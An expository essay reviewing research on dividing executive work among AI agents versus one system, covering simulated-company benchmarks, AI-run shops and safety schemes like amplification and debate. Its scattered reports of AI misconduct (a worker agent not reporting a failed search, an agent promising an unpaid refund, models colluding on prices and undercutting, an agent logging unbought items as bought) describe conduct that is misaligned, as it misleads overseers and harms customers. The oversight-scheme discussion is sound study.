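The kind of text in the context also matters. In an earlier trial, the same model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. Its error rate rose only from 5.5% to 6%. But at the greatest length, a quarter of its responses left out the answer line that the opening instructions required, while none did without the extra text. An agent given a company's whole archive might likewise get the valuation right but fail to apply a condition the board set at the beginning.

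### Several tries at each step

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, seem to contradict the theorems that favor a single agent. They prove that a team's advantage over a single agent grows with a task's depth (the number of steps in sequence) and its width (the range of abilities each step needs). The advantage grows without limit as depth increases.

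Their team doesn't divide the task, though. All *N* agents attempt every step, and a selector picks the right answer with probability *r* whenever at least one agent has found it. If each agent gets a step right with probability *σ*, then over *d* steps the chances of success are

one agent: *σ*<sup>d</sup>  team: [*r*(1 − (1 − *σ*)<sup>N</sup>)]<sup>d</sup>

With *σ* = 0.9, *r* = 0.98 and three agents, the team gets each step right 97.9% of the time. Over ten steps, the team succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Over fifty steps, the team's success rate falls to 35% and the single agent's to 0.5%.

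As Anchan and Sen point out, the team in this theorem gets *N* times as much computing as the single agent, no agent loses accuracy from a long context, and no agent hands anything to another. The theorem also assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If three copies share the same wrong belief about a market, asking all three is no better than asking one. The theorem is a good argument for making repeated attempts at a task, but it isn't evidence that an agent with limited context can do part of a strategic decision.

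A team can split a task and attempt each part repeatedly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used AI agents to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. By Anchan and Sen's account, each subtask was a single move, and agents voted on it until one answer was far enough ahead. Even one mistake per 100,000 moves would leave only about a 0.005% chance of making a million correct moves (0.99999^1,000,000).

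The result shows that enormous tasks can be split when each handoff includes everything the next agent needs. Each agent received the exact position of every disk and didn't need to know the earlier moves. A memo is unlikely to give an executive's successor everything they need.

### Which tasks gain

Experiments on a wider range of tasks give mixed results, as the model predicts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that teams did 39% to 70% worse than single agents on sequential planning but better on some other tasks. Its formula for predicting when a team helps explained only 37% of the variation. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that for some tasks, extra agents can take in more material if they communicate a lot, but can't reduce the number of steps that have to follow one another.

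An audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, summarized by Anchan and Sen, found that six systems that automatically design teams of agents mostly did worse than a simpler method, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is used. The simpler method often cost less than a tenth as much. But on a task with many investors' transactions buried in long price tables, dividing the work in a way designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost 16% more. The automated systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task.

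The experts gave each investor a separate pair of agents, one to extract the figures and one to calculate. An investor's trades depend on that investor's earlier trades but not on anyone else's, so this division kept connected steps together and no information had to pass between pairs. This is much what Simon would have recommended for a near-decomposable system.

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) gives a more exact account of where to divide a task. It represents each task as a network and links two steps if the later one would go noticeably worse without information from the earlier one. A *bridge* is a link whose removal splits the network in two. If a lawyer's opinion on an acquisition matters only to the decision whether to bid, one bridge connects the legal work to everything else. If the opinion also changes the price, the financing and the plan for merging the factories,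 and those affect one another, removing any one link would not separate the legal work from the rest.

The paper compares a single agent with three existing kinds of team and with its own system, which adds another agent only where it predicts a bridge. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from July 2026.

| Task | One agent | Existing teams | Team split at expected bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
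| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing software from a description | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday assignments | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Yuan and colleagues analyzed the finished work and found fewer bridges in the two coding tasks, where every existing team did worse than the single agent. The everyday assignments had about 2.8 bridges each, and four agents did best on them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, allowing six agents instead of four lowered the score from 71.8 to 64.0.

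It is much easier to draw this network after the work is done than before. Splitting the task where there was no bridge seemed to do more harm than failing to split it at a real one, because workers could get stuck waiting for information that never came. Letting workers look up one another's results when needed also helped. Without this, the score on everyday assignments fell from 71.8 to 66.2. So whoever writes a brief doesn't have to foresee everything if the person working from it can come back with questions.

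### What never reaches the coordinator

A team of AI agents can do worse than a single agent even when the subtasks are independent. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked AI systems for sets of unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books. The single agent could search the web itself, while the team's coordinator had to send every question to a worker agent that could search. On facts from well before the models' training data ended, both got 77% right. On newer facts, the single agent got 75% right and the team 66%. The worst case was GPT-5 on recent economic growth figures, where accuracy fell from 89% with a single agent to 35% with a team.

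Some errors began in the coordinator's instructions. One coordinator needed the publication year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, but assumed it was a film and asked for its release year. Other information was lost on the way back to the coordinator. A worker couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors, but didn't report this, so the coordinator kept sending workers to the same page. Another coordinator received a correct date and rejected it because it remembered a different one.

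Instructions to report failed searches helped only a little, whereas a simple reminder had restored the missing caveats when people passed on economic forecasts. The coordinator's false beliefs would be even harder to fix with a reminder, because it treats them as true. Similarly, an executive who sends a team to study an unfamiliar market may not know which of their own beliefs about it are false, and a worker who sees only the brief can't tell that it describes the wrong problem.

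Part of the trouble is that most models have had little practice at dividing tasks. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, found that models without special training sometimes passed the entire original question to a worker. He therefore trained a small model to divide long documents among copies of itself, each with room for only 8,000 tokens. One training question was how many sections of a document have more sentences with a name than without. Suppose two workers split a section. One finds three sentences with names and one without, and the other finds one with and four without. If they report only "yes" and "no", the coordinator can't work out the answer for the whole section. If they report their counts, it can add them up to get four with names and five without, so the answer is no. To request the counts, the coordinator has to understand the whole question, but it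 doesn't need to read the document.

On a benchmark of such questions, the team roughly matched GPT-5.4, which had the whole document in its context. The team scored 56% and GPT-5.4 scored 54% on documents of 80,000 tokens, and they scored 47% and 48% on documents of 320,000. But when the task was to find a document's most common words, the team's score fell from 100% on short documents to 18% on the longest, because its reports left out too much of the information needed for the final count. Sentence counts can be added together without losing information, but few of the reports that reach a chief executive can be combined that way.

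### Where executive work falls

Some executive work suits a team of agents, such as screening fifty companies as possible acquisitions or following new regulations in twenty countries. These tasks require a lot of reading, but what an agent finds about one company or country rarely changes what to look for in another. The results only have to be brought together once, when somebody compares them.

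Fitting a product, a plant and its financing together resembles writing software. Each choice changes what the others should be, so there may be no clean way to divide the work. The results on coding suggest giving such a decision to one agent, provided that everything relevant fits in its context and the agent can still use that much information well.

Relations with a union or a major customer may go on for years, and the long record raises the attention tax, which favors more frequent handoffs. The handoff tax is probably high too, which favors fewer, because so much depends on things that nobody thought worth writing down. In the ledger example, a handoff tax ten times as high would lengthen the best turn from four or five transactions to about fourteen. This supports changing the person or agent in charge less often, but still changing them eventually.

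Executives also can't count on the gains from repeated tries, because those gains require agents that make different mistakes and someone who can recognize a right answer. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) includes some tasks that resemble executive work, such as conflicts over resources between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief, with incomplete information and no single correct answer. Another language model grades the solutions for qualities such as accuracy, coherence and readiness for use. A high grade is some evidence that a plan is well argued, but it doesn't establish that following the plan would have helped a company.

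Most of these experiments used old or small models. Tran and Kiela and Stojanovska and colleagues tested models from 2025, Ao and colleagues used cheap ones from the same year, and the ledger test used a single model with about 20 billion parameters. It isn't clear how newer models would change the results. They should get less confused by long contexts, which favors the single agent, but they should also write better briefs, which favors dividing the work. In the investor task, the experts' division added 39.5 points for GPT-5 but only 0.5 for the older GPT-4o, presumably because even the small parts were too hard for it. Developers have also begun to train models for teamwork. Sandlund notes that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. However, mathematicians can check a proof without having followed the search for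 it, and people can rarely check a strategy that way.

The investor task may be the most useful model for a large company. Separate agents could handle business units that barely affect one another, and each group of connected decisions could stay with a single agent, as long as someone knew where the connections were.

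## The case for one fully informed AI system, and its record so far

An AI system that had read everything could find the connections between decisions itself, so it might have no reason to divide them among several agents. People who hold this view think splitting executive work was always a way of coping with human limits.

The theorems about agent teams support part of the case for one fully informed AI system, since no team can beat one ideal decision-maker with the same information. But the system also needs that information in a form it can read, and executives get much of theirs by word of mouth. It then has to use what it reads over months or years, while customers, suppliers and staff try to influence it. Economists have mostly studied what would follow if AI could do this. Tests of AI systems running simulated and real companies show how close they have come to doing it.

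### What holds a job together

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) explains the boundaries between jobs as a trade-off. An expert who also does the easier tasks spends expensive time on them. If someone else does them, whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what came before.

Suppose a bid for a company takes ten hours of negotiation, which only a partner at $300 an hour can do, and ten hours of financial modeling, which an analyst at $100 an hour could do. If the partner does both, the bid costs $6,000. If the analyst builds the model, the partner needs another eight hours to understand it, and the total rises to $6,400, so the partner should do both. Now suppose an AI assistant can answer questions about the model, so that the partner needs only two hours to understand it. The total falls to $4,600, and the firm should hire the analyst. This illustrates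 Gans's point that AI that only reduces context loss can regroup tasks into different jobs without automating any of them.

In this example, better transfer of context led to more division, not less. It therefore helps people who want to split executive work at least as much as people who want to give it to one system. The case for one system needs a further step, which is that the system can do the modeling about as cheaply as the analyst. In that case the firm saves nothing by giving the easy tasks to somebody else. (Large AI models cost more to run than small ones, so a weaker version of the reason to split would survive.)

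A second reason to keep work together is that somebody has to check what an AI system produces. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the scientist checks only the report.

Suppose requesting and checking a report takes a scientist 30 minutes per attempt, and the system gets the analysis and the draft right 80% of the time. The scientist then needs 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 minutes on average. If the system also fetches the data, and gets that right 90% of the time, the average rises to 30 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 41.7 minutes. Fetching the data by hand would take 20 minutes, which is faster than the 25 minutes needed to have the system do it as a separate step with its own check, but slower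 than the roughly four minutes it adds when the system produces the whole report.

Demirer and colleagues found the patterns this predicts when they combined lists of occupational tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's AI. The steps that AI carries out tend to be adjacent. AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighboring steps, and it does less in occupations where the steps that suit it are scattered. A language model supplied the order of the steps, so the results depend on how well that order matches the way people work.

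They contrast preparing a lecture, where many steps that suit AI follow one another, with tutoring, where those steps alternate with the student's questions. An executive's day, with its many short conversations, is more like tutoring. If the theory is right, AI will take over little of such a job until it can do nearly all of it, and then the change could be abrupt. The calculation also assumes that a final check catches early mistakes, which are easier to catch in a report than in a plan to buy a rival.

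In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) ask when a person keeps a job that AI can partly do. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can either help with one of them or take it over and leave the other to a human. The human's job shrinks if the tasks are easy to separate, but if they are hard to separate (a "strong bundle"), AI improves the work and the human stays. Negotiating an acquisition and judging what it is worth are probably a strong bundle, because the negotiator has to know immediately what each concession costs. But this protects the negotiator's job only while AI can't do both tasks. A system that can do both can take over the whole job, and then only reasons such as legal responsibility would keep a person in it.

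Some early evidence suggests that AI is changing how people group work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, studied job posts on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Posts related to AI asked for slightly more tasks each, combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before, and offered budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. These differences may reflect demand for new products more than easier transfer of context, and few freelancers set a company's strategy.

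### Copies that share what they know

A large company has too much work for one AI system to do one step at a time, so even a fully informed system would probably run as many copies. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models what would happen to firms in that case. It separates *competence*, which raises output per worker in a firm of any size, from *coordination*, which determines how well output per worker holds up as the firm grows.

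In the paper's worked example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low, so each person's competence is 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scores 4 at both tasks has a competence of 4, which is more than twice any individual's but less than the team's. This is one reason a company might still do better with a management team than with an AI system that beats each manager individually.

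Coordination then limits the size of the firm. In the example, the best number of workers is

1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is the workers' average coordination score. With a human score of 0.75, the best size is 6. A score of 0.9 raises it to 16.5 and a score of 0.99 to 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because each additional worker raises everyone's output. Better competence doesn't change these numbers at all. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, but their general model also has a threshold beyond which AI firms could suddenly become very large.

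They give three reasons why people stay below the threshold. Human attention is finite, knowledge gets lost when people summarize it for one another, and people have their own careers to look after. Copies of one model might avoid all three problems, since they could pursue the same objective and pass on their complete working state, including every document and intermediate step. This would remove the handoff tax, because the copies would not have to summarize their work for one another.

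Sharing notes among copies of an AI system would still use up each copy's attention. Suppose 100 copies each write 10,000 tokens of notes on a different part of a company, and each then reads all the others' notes. Together they write a million tokens but must read 99 million (100 × 99 × 10,000), and each copy ends up with a million tokens in its context. With ten times as many copies, the total reading grows about a hundredfold. The copies would soon need summaries, or some way of deciding which copy needs to read what, and that brings back the problem of knowing which parts of the company are connected.

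Imas and colleagues say that whether AI will cross the threshold is an empirical question. Current systems seem to be well below it. Imas and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers, who have run thousands of agents on mathematical problems, still find it hard to make them coordinate. In training, the agents easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the work.

### Running a simulated startup

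Two unrelated benchmarks from June 2026 share the name CEO-Bench. In the Princeton one, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a single agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business clients, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It has to use sales, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network to infer what each of 26 customer groups wants. Costs often come weeks before the revenue they bring in, and competitors keep improving their products.

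Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. They also wrote a simple program that fixes its prices and product quality tiers, concentrates its advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts capacity to recent demand. The table shows the five models with the most cash at the end of their best run.

| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
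|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.1 million | 0 of 3 |

No other model finished above its starting $1 million, and four went bankrupt every time. Chen and colleagues estimate very loosely that a perfect manager could have earned about $2.2 billion.

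The fixed program makes a few core choices and leaves the rest to routine, which is roughly what Van den Steen says a strategist should do. It beat every model, which suggests that the right core choices matter more than constant attention to everything, at least in this market. But Chen and colleagues found the program's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, while the agents had to find a strategy as they ran the business. A real executive can't rerun the company to see which strategy works.

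All five agents could query the same tables, but the weaker models failed partly because they didn't find out what they needed to know. Each group of customers responds best to one advertising channel, and an agent choosing at random would spend 20% of its money on that channel. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 spent less than that, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 spent more. The two Claude models also made much better forecasts of the company's cash four weeks ahead.

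None of these agents was as fully informed as the fourth view requires. At the start of each simulated week, the software cleared the agent's history and left only its instructions and a file of its own notes. The agent could look up any past sale, but it knew why it had made a decision only if it had written the reason down. In effect, it handed the company to a successor about 70 times. Chen and colleagues cleared the history because other software had not managed the long record reliably enough.

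How well an agent keeps such notes seems to matter a great deal. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, with only the last 20 turns and a page of notes in view. About a third of the clients were dishonest and demanded far more work than agreed. The agent could identify them only by remembering which jobs had gone wrong. Note-taking was the best predictor of success, but in two-thirds of the runs the notes never listed clients to avoid. Half of the models accepted dishonest clients' work more often than an agent choosing at random, and He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to taking such work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million.

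These results are therefore better evidence about written handoffs than about unlimited context. Researchers could test the fourth view directly by running the same model twice in the same simulated company, once with weekly notes and once with the complete record of its earlier work. If the complete record made little difference, the problem would be the model's judgment.

In September, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) made the market more competitive in *CEO Arena*. Eight firms with equal resources, each run by a different model, sell to the same customers for 500 days, and each agent again restarts every week from its notes. The score is the firm's final cash and stock minus its starting value. A program with fixed rules took each model's place in turn, and every model and the program had 24 results each.

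| Who ran the firm | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $117,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 |
| Fixed program | −$47,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 |

Here the two best models clearly beat the program, although Qwen's small profit turned into a loss in one of the repeated runs. Newer models don't seem to explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol lost to the program in the Princeton benchmark and beat the one here. The difference may come from the programs or the markets. For instance, Yan and colleagues chose their program's settings in a market with nine firms and then used it in one with eight.

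GPT-6 Astra seems to have done well by repeatedly cutting surplus stock and unused capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and shrank the firm when demand weakened. Both approaches required the agent to keep several decisions consistent, which is a modest form of integrative judgment. Two current models can evidently do this for 500 simulated days.

### Weighing conflicting advice

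The other CEO-Bench, from *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tests one executive task, moving money between a company's business units, and leaves out the daily running of the company. Models first read advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. The 13 scenarios are set in seven invented companies. A program scores each plan out of 100 for how well it reconciles the advice, whether the shift is as bold as the situation calls for, whether it takes earlier decisions into account and whether it obeys the rules.

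In one scenario, a unit's market is growing fast, but the company has only eight months of cash. The finance chief warns that shifting a large share of resources to the unit could alarm lenders. The technology chief believes the unit can absorb only 6% of the company's resources without new infrastructure, and the marketing chief wants to move 20% to 25% before the opportunity passes. Claude 3.5 Haiku essentially followed the marketing chief, moving 21%, and scored 54. GPT-OSS-20B, the small model from the ledger test, moved 12% and scored 85. Two other models moved 6% and 7%, which was judged too cautious, and scored 61 and 68.

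Overall, Gemma-4-27B averaged 74, GPT-OSS-20B 72, Qwen-Plus 67, Claude 3.5 Haiku 66 and Nemotron-9B 64. Only 5 of the 65 plans broke the rules. The most common fault was moving too little money, which happened in 21 plans. The prompt contained all the information the models needed, so these faults came from failing to integrate it.

It is hard to know how good the judgments were, though. In the scenario above, Gemma scored 82 for moving 14% into the unit that supposedly could absorb only 6%, so the scores depend heavily on which plans the designers found acceptable. The two models that scored best for reconciling advice also scored best for boldness, although Dai and colleagues conclude that models which engage more deeply with conflicting advice act less decisively. They didn't compare the models with human executives, they ran each model only once per scenario, and all five models were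 small or old. The results show how an AI executive can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often a current model would.

### Giving one agent more to do

If one system should handle all the work, it should do at least as well when its responsibilities grow. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) tests this with a simulated soccer club. A Coach chooses the lineup and tactics. A Recruiter does this and also buys players. A Manager does everything the Recruiter does, sells players, and is responsible for the budgets. The club, opponents and scoring stay the same, so any change in results should come from the change in responsibility.

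Zang compared four models with a simple rule-based manager over 32 seasons in each role. The scores are in standard deviations above the rule-based manager's average in 100 earlier seasons.

| Who ran the club | As Coach | As Manager |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek Pro | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Rule-based manager | 0.08 | −0.09 |

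GPT-5.6 was the best of the four models as a coach and by far the worst as a manager. It won 46.1 league points a season as Coach, 58.1 as Recruiter and only 46.8 as Manager. It did nothing at 1.1% of its decision points as Recruiter and at 57.9% as Manager. This is partly because a manager gets more offers that it can sensibly ignore, but GPT-5.6 also made only 1.3 bids for players a season instead of 5.9. It spent £5.7 million less on transfers, but the club was worth no more at the end because its players had lost value.

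GPT-5.6 apparently responded to responsibility for the budget by doing less of everything. A lack of information doesn't explain this, since the Manager could see whatever the Recruiter could. Neither does a general limit on what one agent can handle, because the other three models kept or increased their advantage over the rules. A company that tested the model only as a coach would have missed this.

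All four models worked without memory of earlier decisions. When Zang gave the DeepSeek models software that records past decisions, their results as managers improved by about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Nobody has reported whether this software would have kept GPT-5.6 active. In a longer test, one of the DeepSeek models ran a club for ten years, and its results peaked in the third year.

### Shops and cafés run by AI

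Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. Its customers were real people, who, unlike simulated customers, can forge a letter or talk a shopkeeper into a discount. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models and put another agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive.

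The shops began to make money, but probably not because of Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as the hundred or more it denied. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price instead of part of it. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots.

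Simpler changes helped more. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and could always see what it had paid for each item. A separate agent took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise, leaving Claudius to sell food and drinks. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the roles were clearly separate. Dividing the work into parts that barely affect each other therefore helped the business more than putting a manager over all of it.

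Both agents remained easy to mislead. They were about to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An employee also convinced Claudius that a vote to choose the chief executive's name had made a man called Mihir the actual chief executive. According to Futurism, when Wall Street Journal reporters tried a similar pair of agents with $1,000, the business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

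Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of whole businesses. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent named Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, with the goal of making a profit. It hired staff and chose the products, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as in effect the store's chief executive. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona runs a café. It arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers competently, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that once an old order no longer fits in Mona's context, the agent has no memory of placing it.

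Luna had a similar lapse over a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna acted only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written. People at Andon Labs then reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

Neither business has done well. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that running the AI often costs at least as much as the café takes in. There were no customers during a September visit to the San Francisco store, according to Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* quotes Axel Backlund of Andon Labs as saying that Luna can do each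 task individually, but that perhaps "a strategic element" is missing.

He may be right, but many cafés and gift shops with human owners also fail, and nobody ran a comparable shop with a human in charge. The businesses are also imperfect tests of a single system, because a lead agent hands purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents.

### What newer models have fixed

Lack of information has been the easiest problem to fix. Claudius sold fewer items at a loss after Anthropic showed it the cost of each one, though other changes helped too. But better tools can't supply information that nobody recorded, such as what passers-by think of the shop.

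Newer agents also seem harder to manipulate. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. One gave it a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior colleagues and presented an improper request as official. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused. This is encouraging, but it was one short test by people who had no money at stake.

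Claudius was too generous, but models running simulated vending businesses have sometimes had the opposite problem. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 in a simulated year, well ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, but promised a customer a refund and never paid it. In a later version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, though the contests differed, so the two amounts don't measure progress exactly. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models in the later version coordinated their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A human executive could face legal action for coordinating prices with competitors.

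Persistence is harder to judge. The programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding eight items hidden in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens. A model like that should be able to find an old order for rubber gloves when told what to look for, as it is in the test, but Mona would have had to think of checking for earlier orders. The simulated companies still clear the agent's history every week, so they don't show whether better recall leads to better management.

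The evidence on integration is the most mixed. GPT-6 Astra can keep a simulated firm's prices, stock and spending consistent enough to beat a fixed program. Results so far are weaker when AI systems must also choose the business, as in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they think up businesses and run them with real money. As of December 5, 2026, the 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to call these failures, but they aren't yet evidence that AI can find a good strategy on its own.

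Keeping everything in one system can also cause problems that dividing the work would avoid. Vendo resisted the forged letter, but when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Most of those orders were unrelated, so a separate agent could have handled each with a one-line brief.

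## Safety schemes that split work into small parts

Giving each of Vendo's orders to its own agent would have made the event easier to supply. AI safety researchers instead want to split work so that people can check it and AI systems have less room to pursue their own aims. An AI system can write a business plan too complicated for any director to evaluate, and the company may not learn for years whether the plan was good. A director might still be able to check each of the hundred small steps behind it. Splitting the work also limits what each system can influence. A system given only a question about exchange rates, with no mention of the acquisition it relates to, can't easily steer that acquisition.

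For the same reason, it can't warn anyone that the acquisition is a mistake. The main proposals deal with this problem in different ways, but each is meant to help an *overseer*, the person or system that checks an AI system's work and rewards, corrects or rejects it.

### Learning from a team of copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks too large for a person to do or judge. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge the designs badly, and it takes about ten years to see how a transit system turns out. Training an AI on a quick substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, might teach it to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

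Amplification gives a person several copies of an AI model. To answer a hard question, she asks one copy a smaller question, reads the answer, asks another, and finally writes her own answer to the original question. Training has four parts, which run side by side:

1. People answer many questions this way and record every smaller question they ask.
2. A second model learns to imitate how people choose the smaller questions and combine the answers.
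3. The second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give the same final answers without any help.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets right only what she could have answered alone. Once the model has learned those answers, she can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too. If this keeps working, the model eventually approximates an enormous team of copies of her. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, and combines it with having the person and her copies periodically inspect the model during training.

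For the transit system, she might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into questions about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Combining the answers takes value judgments, which the model is supposed to learn from her along the way. This example starts with two finished designs, so it divides only the work of comparing them. Someone would still have to think of a better design, as the executives at Procter & Gamble thought of a more prestigious Olay.

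The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy. The gain can be small because it compounds. If the team is 10% better than a single copy and the model learns everything the team can do, 25 rounds multiply the model's ability by 1.1^25, or about 11. But if the model loses a tenth of the team's ability whenever it learns to imitate the team, each round multiplies its ability by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and it slowly gets worse.

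Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model are easier to organize than people, because they have no office politics and can work one after another. They also concede that solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They answer that amplification has to divide the work only during training. The finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way, using all the context at once. This makes amplification less restrictive than it sounds, but it also means an overseer can't check the finished model's work by reading the small steps.

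### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Amplification relies on factored cognition, which means combining many small contributions. Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She also has 100 assistants who are as capable as she is. Each assistant has 15 minutes too, but they work so fast that she gets their answers immediately.

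Suppose an executive has 15 minutes and 100 assistants to help her decide which of 100 countries her company should leave. Alone, she could look into one or two. In the first round, she gives each assistant a country and gets back a score, so 101 people do about 25 hours of work in those 15 minutes. In the second round, each assistant also has 100 assistants, and can ask them about the country's customers, taxes and competitors. Now 10,101 people do about 2,525 hours of work, more than one full-time employee does in a year.

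Her 15 minutes limit how many assistants she can use. If she uses all 100, she has nine seconds to write each question and read the answer. If she needs a minute for each and five minutes to think, she can use only ten. When everyone has ten assistants, two rounds involve 111 people and 28 hours of work. It takes four rounds to involve more than 10,000 people, and what the people at the bottom find must then stay intact through four handoffs to reach her.

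The countries are also an easy case because they barely affect one another. If one warehouse served both Spain and Portugal, leaving Portugal might make sense only if the company left Spain too. An assistant who saw only Portugal wouldn't suggest leaving both, so somebody would have to think of asking about the two countries together.

Workers with little time can still handle a large archive. In an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker summarizing a book sees its first sentence and a pointer, which is a label that opens the next part. She can hand the pointer to an assistant without reading what it leads to. This method assumes that people can ask good questions about material they haven't read. Christiano and colleagues hope that something similar is possible for a hundred-page design document.

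### Debate

In *debate*, the AI systems can see everything, but the judge's view is limited. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where the judge should go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear about beaches or the weather, because each debater raises the point most likely to win.

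The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead both debaters to be honest. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

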